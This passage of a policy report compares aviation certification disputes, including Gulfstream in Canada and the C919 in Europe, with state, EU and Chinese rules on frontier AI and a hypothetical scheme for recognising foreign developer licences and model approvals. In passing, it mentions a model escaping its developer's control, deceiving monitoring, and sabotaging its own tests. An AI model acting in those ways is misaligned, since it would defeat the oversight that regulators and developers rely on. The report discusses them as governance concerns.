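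The other reading is that the threat overrode a safety review, and the main evidence for it is the timing. On 10 February the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said he thought the issues with Canada had been resolved and expected an announcement. Five days later, on a Sunday morning, a Transport Canada official signed the certificate for the G500 and G600. Transport Canada did not announce the approval, and journalists found it days later, according to Flying's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G500, G600*.

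The Canadian government denied that politics had affected the result. Bloomberg's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026) reports that transport minister Steven MacKinnon said he did not interfere in certification, but also that his department said it wanted to protect safety "while maintaining market access on both sides of the border." Market access is a legitimate concern for a transport department, but it has no bearing on whether a fuel system works in the cold.

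For the G500 and G600, the threat probably sped up a review that was nearly finished. The special condition dates from December, and a Canadian publication that forms part of the G500's approval has a 2025 number. Canada kept its additional requirements and limited the approval to three aircraft. There is no sign that it dropped a safety requirement for these two models.

The G700 and G800 approvals are more worrying. Transport Canada had argued for full-scale tests, which were not due until June. Yet it approved both jets in February by amending the certificate of an older model, the G650, ch-aviation reports. Gulfstream may have shown it test results in private. Otherwise, Canada must have accepted a temporary solution it had criticised two years earlier. When reporters asked about political pressure, MacKinnon replied, "There were applications in," which doesn't explain what had changed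 (The Deep Dive, *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 Jets, Closing Aviation Dispute With Washington*).

The threat almost certainly affected when Canada decided, and it may have affected what evidence Canada accepted for the two newer jets. The claim that Canada had been protecting Bombardier is weaker, because it rests mostly on a delay that has other possible explanations. *Gulfstream G500, G600 Get Transport Canada Nod* (Lynch, 2026) reports one from James Viola, the head of the manufacturers' association GAMA, who said that certifying authorities sometimes get out of alignment and need to recalibrate.

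### The C919 in Europe

The C919 is a single-aisle airliner made by Comac, a Chinese state-owned company. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) certified it in September 2022, and Comac had delivered 37 to Chinese airlines by July 2026. European airlines can't operate it until EASA validates the design.

The EU and China have had an aviation safety agreement since 2020. Validation under such an agreement can take about six months, according to Avioradar, but only between agencies that have worked together for a long time. In April 2025 EASA's head, Florian Guillermet, expected the C919's certification to take another three to six years, according to the South China Morning Post (2025). That would mean certification between 2028 and 2031.

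The aircraft is partly familiar to EASA. Its engines are nearly identical to a type used on the A320neo, and many other components are Western. But EASA still has to assess how Comac has combined them. Aviation A2Z (2026) describes four phases: studying the design, checking compliance on the ground, flying the aircraft, and resolving any remaining questions before certification.

EASA's pilots began flying the C919 in Shanghai around the end of 2025. By July 2026 they were finishing the flight tests, which included stalls, and had found "no major hardware risks", according to two unnamed sources quoted in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). That phrase does not cover software or the safety analysis behind it, which is where Boeing went wrong with the MAX. The same sources warned that certification was not imminent. In late November, *Beyond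 Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) still described European validation as taking several years.

### Judging a regulator by watching it certify a jet

EASA has to judge both the C919 and the Chinese regulator that approved it. The FAA had the same problem earlier with the ARJ21, a Chinese regional jet with about 90 seats that Comac now sells as the C909.

The United States and China signed their aviation safety agreement in 2005. It provides a legal framework, while separate procedures set out which products each authority will validate and how much of the other's work it can use. The FAA had certified a small Chinese turboprop, the Harbin Y-12, in the 1990s. But a jet airliner is far more complex, and the FAA didn't know whether CAAC could certify one to a standard the FAA would accept.

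The FAA therefore used the ARJ21 as a test case, in what became known as a shadow certification. Chinese engineers assessed the aircraft and made the findings. FAA staff followed parts of their work to see whether the engineers asked the right questions and recognised poor answers.

If the ARJ21's brakes performed worse in a test than Comac had predicted, an FAA observer could see whether CAAC's engineers demanded a redesign, asked for another test, or accepted a weak explanation. The observer could not learn this from CAAC's procedures manual. Seeing CAAC refuse something would be especially useful, because the manufacturer belongs to the same state and the jet was a matter of national prestige.

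The FDA learned about European inspectorates in a similar way, by observing their audits, and CAAC, like those inspectorates, knew when it was being watched. But each audit took days, whereas the ARJ21 first flew in 2008 and did not get its Chinese certificate until the end of 2014. An observer of a live project has to wait for the manufacturer to solve its problems. It can also be hard to tell whether a delay is due to an inexperienced manufacturer or a regulator that is rightly refusing to give way.

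A single project also covers only some of the problems a regulator will face. A team that handles the ARJ21's wings well may still struggle with the software of a larger aircraft, so a successful shadow certification would justify relying on CAAC for similar work, but not for every later design.

The ARJ21 exercise had still not led to FAA approval by March 2024, although the jet entered service in China in 2016, according to Fortune (2024). In 2017 the American and Chinese authorities signed broader procedures for using each other's work on design, production and continuing safety. The procedures give a large Chinese aircraft a route to FAA validation, but the FAA still decides how much to check.

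EASA is testing CAAC's work more directly by flying the C919. If its pilots get the same results as China's pilots, EASA has some reason to check less on the next Comac aircraft, but if they find a fault that CAAC missed, it will want to know how that happened.

### China's other route

Without waiting for Europe's approval, CAAC has sought acceptance of Comac's jets one country at a time, mostly for the smaller C909, according to Wu. Indonesia required evacuation demonstrations and 100 hours of proving flights before its airline TransNusa could operate the jet. Laos issued its own acceptance certificate, and Brunei accepted the jet's airworthiness separately. On 9 November 2026, CAAC and Thailand's regulator signed a memorandum on accepting Chinese-approved aviation products, though Thailand still makes the final decision.

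These approvals give the C909 a service record outside China, which EASA and the FAA could use as evidence. Nine of the jets have carried more than 700,000 passengers for airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam. But this record gives EASA less evidence about the C919, which no foreign airline has yet put into service. Air China flies the C919 to Mongolia, but the Chicago Convention allows that without Mongolian approval of the design.

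### The delayed Airbus deliveries

China also seems to have put pressure on Europe. In April 2026 Airbus said that an "administrative topic" had held up almost 20 aircraft bound for China in the first quarter, but that the problem was over. In May, Bloomberg reported that CAAC had been delaying the final approval that lets new Airbus jets enter the country, to show impatience over Comac's certification. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*China stalls Airbus approvals to pressure Europe on homegrown Chinese jets*), but two people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that China had appeared to do so (*Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases*, 2026).

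Airbus built up about $5.8 billion of inventory in the quarter, mainly because of the halted deliveries. But China released the aircraft without getting a European certificate in return. EASA said its work was progressing with China's full cooperation. EASA's flight tests sped up in 2026, according to Air Data News, but nothing shows that the Airbus delay was the reason.

China had held up individual aircraft whose design it had already approved, much as the White House proposed to do with new Bombardiers. Neither government had to claim that the aircraft were unsafe. China's action was harder for lawyers and other regulators to challenge because China never acknowledged it, whereas the White House made its threat in public.

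Transport Canada could approve the Gulfstreams quickly because it could rely on the FAA for most of the work, as it had for decades. EASA can't do the same with the C919 because it has no comparable record of CAAC's findings on large aircraft. However much pressure China applies, a quick approval would mean skipping that work.

It would also do Comac little good. *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026) reports that the parent company of Malaysia Airlines is interested in the C919 but would prefer it to have Western certification first. A European certificate would reassure such a customer only if the customer believed EASA had been free to refuse it.

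## What AI laws and proposals say about recognising foreign oversight

A government that wanted to rely on another country's oversight of AI would seldom have a certificate to start from, whereas EASA's review of the C919 starts from one issued by the Chinese regulator. The United States and the EU require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to publish documents and report serious incidents, but not to hold a *developer licence* (a permission based on an assessment of the company) or a *model approval* (a permission based on evidence about one model). A few legal clauses would let an authority accept checks made elsewhere or compliance with another government's rules, but there is no public sign that anyone has used them.

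### What companies must do before releasing a model

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on *frontier models*, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws apply to any developer whose models are available in those states, which in effect means every major developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

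California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they will do about the risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident could be an attack with a biological weapon that the model helped to create, or the model's escape from its developer's control. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. California does not approve these documents, but it can penalise a company that makes false statements about its risks or breaks its own framework.

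New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it closer to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version left out the outside audits included in earlier drafts.

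Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether it has substantially complied with the law's main duties and to assess its internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer then publishes the report with redactions, and state officials who ask for access can also receive a redacted version.

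From January 2027, Illinois will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A company gets the statement by paying a fee and filing details such as its name, offices and owners. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the company does not have to show that it can manage dangerous models.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for *high-risk systems*, which are AI systems for sensitive uses such as sorting job applications. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict it, but it does not approve models before release. A high-risk system must undergo a check called a conformity assessment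 before it goes on sale, but for many uses the company does the check itself.

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator if it offers the Chinese public a service that can influence public opinion. Local officials review the company's material, and in practice a chatbot needs a completed filing before its public launch. The measures do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. The assessment also covers political content, such as incitement to subvert state power, so a European regulator could learn little from a successful filing about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

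| Rules | Required before release | Outside check | Provision nearest to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Documentation, and risk assessment for the most capable models | The Commission can evaluate a model | None |
| EU, high-risk systems | Conformity assessment | An approved assessment body in some cases | Foreign assessment bodies, if their country has an agreement with the EU |
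| California | Framework and transparency report | None required | Federal rules on incident reporting |
| New York | Framework, transparency report and disclosure statement | None required | Federal rules on incident reporting |
| Illinois | Transparency report and disclosure statement, with a framework from 2028 | Annual audit from 2028 | Federal rules that also cover risk and audits |
| China, public generative AI services | Security assessment and filing | The regulator's review | None for foreign assessments |

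The California, New York and Illinois laws are so similar that they have effectively become a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But none of the three has a clause for accepting another state's paperwork. If a company learned in February 2027 that its model had deceived the company's monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, it would have 72 hours to report this to New York and Illinois, and 15 days to report it to California. All three reports would contain much the same facts.

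### Foreign assessment bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to recognising foreign oversight in Article 39, which concerns the organisations that carry out some of the conformity assessments. A *notified body* is an organisation, often a private company, that an EU member state has authorised to assess products. A similar organisation outside the EU "may be authorised to carry out the activities of notified bodies" if its country has an agreement with the EU. It must either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, such as independence and competence, or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". The European Commission's *Article 39* page gives the text as of July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments, which left the article unchanged.

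If Canada signed such an agreement, a Canadian laboratory could assess a face-recognition system against the EU's requirements, and the developer could use the laboratory's certificate to sell the system in Europe. The EU would be trusting the laboratory to apply European rules, as it trusted American laboratories under the telecommunications annex of 1998, but it would not be accepting Canada's AI law or a Canadian regulator's decision.

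The article also leaves out general-purpose models, including the frontier models that worry governments most. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*, the Act defines conformity assessment as showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements for such systems. General-purpose models come under a different chapter, which has no notified bodies. An American audit of a frontier model therefore could not qualify under Article 39, however thorough it was.

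The EU intends to use Article 39. *Recital 127*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls on the European Commission to "pursue the conclusion of mutual recognition agreements with third countries", and links this to the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization. Article 39 has applied since August 2025, but there is no public sign of an agreement that uses it. There has also been little for a foreign body to assess, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the main high-risk requirements, which were originally due to start in August 2026.

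### Federal standards in the state laws

The American clauses let a company follow a federal standard in place of a state one. California's works as follows:

1. The state's emergency services office designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its standards for reporting incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
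2. A developer declares to the office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law.
4. If the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, the office must withdraw the designation.

New York's clause is almost the same as California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it "federal reciprocity", although nothing obliges the federal government to accept a report made under New York's rules. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* also requires the developer to send New York a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. California's clause does not require this, so a company that chose the federal route might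 stop reporting to California.

California and New York accept a federal standard only for incident reporting, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, but in Illinois a federal standard could take the place of all the Act's requirements. Illinois also sets stricter conditions, since the federal standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the state's own and require independent audits at least as demanding.

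All three clauses recognise another authority's rules but not its findings. The FDA accepts an Irish inspector's conclusion that a mixing vessel was dirty. California, by contrast, would accept only that a federal reporting rule is as good as its own, and could still decide whether a company had followed that rule. This limited recognition would spare companies some duplicate work without requiring the state to judge whether federal officials are competent.

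The clauses could also make a voluntary standard compulsory, because they cover federal guidance documents that state a standard without imposing it. If a federal agency published suitable guidance and California designated it, a developer that declared its intent to follow the guidance would break state law by ignoring it. The developer could withdraw its declaration, but it would then have to meet California's own rules again.

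No company can have used the New York or Illinois clauses yet, because neither law is in force. There is no public sign that California has designated anything, and it has had few options. Federal policy has favoured voluntary, industry-led measures, according to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology writes standards but does not enforce them.

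### An Illinois bill that would have accepted European rules

One American bill, SB 3444, went beyond federal standards by also recognising EU rules. Introduced in Illinois in February 2026, it would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harm they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a report on each model. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer with a substantially similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security rules under Article 56 of the AI Act, which provides for codes of practice on general-purpose models.

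The bill offered two other routes. A developer could sign an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for testing and let the agency release information about those already on the market. Or it could comply with another state's substantially similar framework. The three enacted laws have no such recognition between states.

SB 3444 would have given European rules legal effect in Illinois without a treaty. A developer would only have had to agree to be bound by them. The bill did not require European officials to have checked the company or found that it complied, so a developer could have gained legal protection in Illinois while failing to meet its commitments in Europe. Recognition on these terms would have given Illinois no evidence that the developer's models were safe. SB 315, which the governor signed in July, accepts only federal standards.

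### Government institutes and their joint tests

If a regulator wanted to use foreign findings about a frontier model, the most obvious sources would be government AI institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. They are not licensing authorities, and have largely depended on companies for voluntary access.

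In 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded version of the American company Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before its release. They published their results together but used partly different tests. On hacking, the American institute found the model slightly behind the best comparison model, while the British institute found it ahead on its own set of tasks. Both results could be right, but a regulator that read only one would have formed a different impression of the model depending on which it read.

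A wider network of institutes, including those of Singapore, Japan and Canada, has tried to deal with such differences. Its first joint exercise, in November 2024, tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could affect the results. A later exercise, led by Singapore, tested two models whose weights anyone could download, using more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the AI systems that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers about which were safe.

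These exercises help prepare for recognition by showing what a foreign finding would have to include. "The model failed to produce a working attack" means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the testers allowed, which tools the model had, and who decided that it had failed. The network has been comparing methods, but none of its members has promised to accept another's result.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

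Outside evaluators have recently gained closer access than most government testers have had. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared the METR staff to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

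OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on the scope of each one's work. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redactions can make an assessment of an AI developer hard for a foreign regulator to check. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. A foreign regulator can therefore read METR's estimate but cannot check much of the reasoning behind it. The FDA would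 have the same difficulty if an Irish factory could black out parts of the inspection report before the FDA saw it.

METR has still criticised Anthropic under this arrangement, saying publicly that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. But METR has access because Anthropic invited it. Unlike a bank examiner, it has no legal right to enter and cannot order a correction. A regulator could rely on METR's work in the looser sense, by using it as evidence, but METR issues no official decision that another country could recognise.

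### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed plan for recognition across borders predates most of these laws. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models. Governments would agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI, and the organisation would check whether each country's regulator met them. National authorities would still supervise their own companies. The proposal was partly modelled on ICAO, which audits how well states oversee aviation.

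The plan relies on trade restrictions for enforcement. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains "embody" AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries, and the organisation could make both measures a condition of certification. The restrictions would give governments a reason to meet the standards even if they did not otherwise care about them.

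Central certification would also require far fewer assessments. If 20 countries each assessed the other 19, they would need 380 assessments, whereas a single organisation would need 20. The FDA's experience with 28 inspectorates suggests that this saving could matter a lot.

The import ban would be hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell by looking at a car whether its designers used an AI model from an uncertified country. Restricting the AI services or the chips would be more practical. The sanction would also be hard to apply to the United States, which is home to most of the leading developers but has no binding federal system for overseeing them. A strict organisation might have to refuse it certification, and other governments would then have to cut their own economies off from American AI or admit that the sanction did not apply to the country where it mattered most.

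No such organisation exists. Governments have taken up some parts of the plan separately, including common testing methods and controls on chip exports. But the export controls serve national security, and a country cannot escape them by showing that it regulates AI well.

### Federal proposals in the United States

The United States may yet develop a federal system that other countries could assess. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". It provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according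 to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress released in June 2026, would go further by requiring audits of leading developers twice a year and freezing state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Its audits might have met Illinois's conditions for an equivalent federal standard. But if the freeze covered the states' frontier laws, it would have displaced those laws, and the states could not have used the recognition clauses in them.

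In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined stronger legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases it on five principles:

- **Risk assessment:** Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- **Testing and auditing:** Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic.
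- **Speed limits:** A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing:** The government could block training that it considered too risky.

The last principle would bring the United States closest to a model approval, since a regulator would have to decide whether a training run could go ahead. Another government could examine and perhaps accept that decision and the evidence for it. But none of the five principles concerns recognition. Internationally, Amodei proposes that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

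Amodei runs a company that the legislation would regulate, and rules that Anthropic already follows would cost it less than they would cost its competitors. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but it is not evidence that the rules are wrong. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the outline met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### The Manchester Compact

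Britain wants to start with an international agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to conclude during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

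Of the Compact's aims, independent checks are the most relevant to recognition, but the announcement does not settle who would approve the experts or whether one country would have to accept the conclusions of experts approved by another. It mentions neither certification nor trade sanctions, so the Compact in its present form is much weaker than the 2023 plan. More detail should come soon, because the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

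Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could then rely on its work before any treaty exists. A government with no testers of its own could ask the institute to evaluate a model, then read the results and make its own decision. WHO's guidance on medicines allows the same one-way arrangement.

Britain has no AI licensing system. The government has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The drug and aviation agreements, by contrast, were made between regulators that had already been inspecting factories and certifying aircraft for decades. Agreeing on common standards first could keep national rules from diverging, but countries will have no record of decisions by which to judge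 a foreign regulator until those standards are applied to companies.

The diplomacy will also be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The science is another obstacle. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree on how to run a test and what to disclose than on which results make a model safe enough to release.

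## Extending recognition to AI developer licences and model approvals

Even if governments agreed on how to test AI models, each would still have to decide how far to rely on another country's permission. The following example is hypothetical, because no country yet issues both a developer licence and a model approval.

Northgate, an invented AI company, has its staff and computers in state A. A's regulator has assessed the company's security, staff and testing procedures and given it a developer licence. The regulator has also examined evidence about Northgate's newest model and approved its release. Northgate now wants to sell access to the model in state B, where the law requires both permissions. Customers in B would use the model over the internet and never hold a copy.

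Most real governments seem unlikely to go as far as A and B soon. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Since then, the US federal government has actively opposed state rules on frontier AI, and international meetings have shifted their focus from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

B should treat developer licences and model approvals separately. A licence resembles the approval of a drug factory or repair station, because it covers an organisation whose staff and practices change. A model approval is closer to an aircraft's type certificate, because it covers one design.

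### Accepting A's findings or A's decision

In the US–EU drug agreement, accepting an inspection report means relying on its facts. B could handle the licence the same way. If A's inspectors found that 60 employees could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), B could accept that figure and still tell Northgate to cut it to 20. This wouldn't work if A's report contained only conclusions, such as "access controls are adequate". Drug inspectors have had decades to learn what a useful report looks like, much longer than AI inspectors have had.

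For the model, validation is the better precedent. B would examine a few subjects itself, accept A's findings on the rest and issue its own approval. In aviation, though, most findings state that a design meets a particular rule, and the rule already sets the required level of safety. A finding about Northgate's model might be that it failed to break into a test network in 500 attempts. Whether A considers the model safe enough to release on that basis depends on how much risk A will accept. B can use the finding, but it has no reason to adopt A's risk tolerance.

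B could get many of these findings from documents that developers already have to write. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* argues that the technical files and model reports required by the EU's AI Act make test results "auditable and transferable" to other companies and regulators.

B's approval should also have a limited scope. Under EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures*, the FAA and EASA accept each other's approvals of many pieces of equipment, but this does not permit anyone to install the equipment in a particular aircraft. Similarly, B could approve Northgate's model for general use without letting a hospital use it to set drug doses.

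### Assessing A's regulator

The seven criteria that the FDA applies to European inspectorates would need little rewriting for the licence. B would check whether A's regulator has the legal power to inspect Northgate, manages conflicts of interest and employs people who can recognise bad security. The FDA's evidence requirements are harder to transfer. It asked each inspectorate for four inspection reports and a recent audit by its European peers. A may supervise only three developers, so four reports could be all it has, and AI regulators have no programme for auditing one another.

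B could recognise A for only part of the work, as the FDA did with Malta and Slovakia. For instance, B might accept A's findings on the security of buildings and computers but not on whether Northgate's staff would notice a model sabotaging its own tests.

B could judge A's work on models by watching it evaluate one, as the FAA did in its shadow certification of China's ARJ21 jet. If the model did surprisingly badly at hacking, B's experts could see whether A's testers checked that the model's tools were working or simply recorded a reassuring score. The ARJ21 exercise took years, whereas a model evaluation may take weeks, so B could watch several. But a team that is good at testing hacking may know little about biology, so B would have to judge each subject separately.

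Northgate might also have built its model by further training one from a third country, C. In a similar case in aviation, EASA recognises an American export certificate for an aircraft designed in a third country only if that country has agreements with both the United States and the EU for that class of aircraft. An equivalent rule for AI would keep B from having to rely on A's trust in C if B didn't share it. The rule would be hard to apply, however, if neither Northgate nor A knew how C's developer had trained the original model.

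### Which standards and tests count

B could set special conditions for the licence wherever its rules differed from A's in important ways, as the FAA and EASA do for repair stations. If A gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and B gave them 72 hours, A's inspectors would check that Northgate could meet B's deadline. The inspectors would need proper training in B's rules, which US auditors found to be a weak point of the repair station arrangement.

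The model would need an equivalent of an aircraft's certification basis. But fixing the requirements as of a particular date, as aviation regulators do, would be risky for AI, because a test can become too easy within months, or its answers can end up in a model's training data. B could instead fix the aim, such as "no substantial help in making a biological weapon", and require A to test for it with current methods. As in aviation, B would decide how to interpret its own rule, even when A ran the tests.

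A and B would still have to agree on how to run the tests and read the results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) suggests that the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI institute could align how they set and measure risk thresholds, so that each could recognise the other's measurements.

Mutual recognition of model approvals may be realistic only between countries with similar attitudes to risk. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considered safety thresholds a good subject for standards among like-minded countries. For a group that included the United States and China, it suggested standards for processes and management, such as incident response plans. If that is right, more countries could recognise each other's developer licences than model approvals.

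### Evidence that A may not want to share

The drug agreement's duty to send reports on request would be harder for A to accept. A leaked report on a tablet factory would mainly hurt the factory's owner, but a leaked report on Northgate's security could show a thief how to reach the model's weights, which would endanger people in both countries. A might therefore send B most of the report and let B's inspectors read the rest in A's offices.

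Evidence about the model can be even more dangerous. To test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, A's testers need difficult questions and correct answers, and both could help an attacker. EASA's engineers can ask for the results of a brake test without creating this risk. B could ask A to run some of B's own questions and return only the scores, or B could send two experts to watch.

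The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists similar precautions as options. The two European bodies could avoid sharing sensitive risks they discover, and separately monitor highly sensitive incidents such as cyberattacks on AI companies. This is sensible, but B would have to trust A most on these subjects, because they are the ones it could check least. If A withheld so much that B couldn't follow its reasoning, B should run its own tests or refuse the approval.

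### Changes that need a new review

B could renew Northgate's licence every two years, as the FAA usually does with a European repair station's certificate, but Northgate may train several models and hire hundreds of people in that time. B would also want prompt notice of a new owner, a new head of security or a new computing site.

B could handle changes to the model by adapting the three aviation routes: acceptance, streamlined validation and technical validation. The table is part of the hypothetical example.

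| Change | Possible route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New menus in Northgate's app | Acceptance | The model stays the same |
| A move to different computer chips | Streamlined validation | A can check that the model's answers haven't changed in any important way |
| Launch in another language | Technical validation of the safeguards | Safeguards can be weaker in some languages |
| Further training to improve programming | Technical validation of hacking ability | The same skills may help an attacker |
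| Permission to run programs or make payments | Technical validation with those tools | Earlier tests didn't cover these actions |
| A new model | Technical validation | The earlier findings may no longer apply |

The aviation procedures define a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on characteristics such as an aircraft's weight, balance, strength or reliability. An engineer can usually calculate beforehand whether a heavier seat would have such an effect. But developers can't reliably predict what further training will do to a model, so they have to test the changed model to find out whether the change was minor. Northgate would have to run a fixed set of tests after every change and send A the results.

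B could then sample the changes that A accepted on its behalf. The FAA and EASA do this once a year, but Northgate might replace the model several times in a year, so B would need to sample every few weeks, at least at first.

### Refusing and suspending

If a whistleblower contradicted A's report on Northgate's security, B could respond in three ways modelled on the drug agreement. It could reject the report and explain why, ask A to inspect again, or use a safeguard clause to inspect Northgate itself. Inspecting Northgate itself would be difficult if A treated the company's computers as a matter of national security, and B would then have to decide whether to keep Northgate out of its market.

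B could also suspend its recognition of A's regulator, but this threat might not be credible. If A supervised most of the leading developers, B's businesses could lose access to many of the best models. Measures limited to one company or one kind of finding would be easier to use.

B would have issued its own approval of the model, so it could suspend that approval without A's consent, as EASA did with the 737 MAX. In one way this would be easier than grounding an aircraft, since Northgate could cut off customers in B within hours. But it would protect B less than keeping an aircraft out of Europe protects Europe from a crash, because a criminal in A could still use Northgate's model to attack a hospital in B.

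B therefore depends on A even after B has closed its own market. The drug annex, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires each side to maintain a system for quickly alerting the other to defects, recalls and other problems. The FAA and EASA agree in the aviation procedures to help each other investigate suspected violations. For AI, these duties could matter more than the power to suspend.

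The disputes over Gulfstream and Airbus show why B should also explain a suspension publicly. It could publish its reasons, without the dangerous details, and tell Northgate what evidence would end the suspension. Otherwise A might suspect B of protecting a local competitor.

### Deadlines and the pace of new models

New AI models come out much more often than new aircraft. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The table compares the gaps between these releases with the time that drug and aviation regulators take.

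| Step or release | Time |
|---|---|
| Sending a drug inspection report | Up to 30 days |
| Answering a request for another drug inspection | Up to 15 days |
| Assessing a foreign drug inspectorate | Up to 70 days after translation |
| Streamlined validation of an aircraft product | 15 to 45 working days, or about 3 to 9 weeks |
| EASA's approval of the HondaJet after the FAA's | 167 days |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 97 days |
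| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 29 days |
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 | 75 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | 111 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 73 days |

The range for streamlined validation comes from GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2024), which examined US procedures with five major markets. The five gaps between AI releases average 77 days.

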